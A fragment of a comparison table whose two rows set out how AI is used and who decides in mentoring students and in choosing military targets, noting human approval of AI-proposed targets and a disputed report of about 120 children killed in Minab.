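| Mentoring students | Little | Hard to measure and slow to appear | The teacher | Often | Decision support at most | Educators automate it less than evaluation |
| Choosing military targets | The analysis is | Deaths that nobody can undo | Commanders | Should not count | AI helps propose targets; a person approves | About 120 children killed in Minab; cause disputed |
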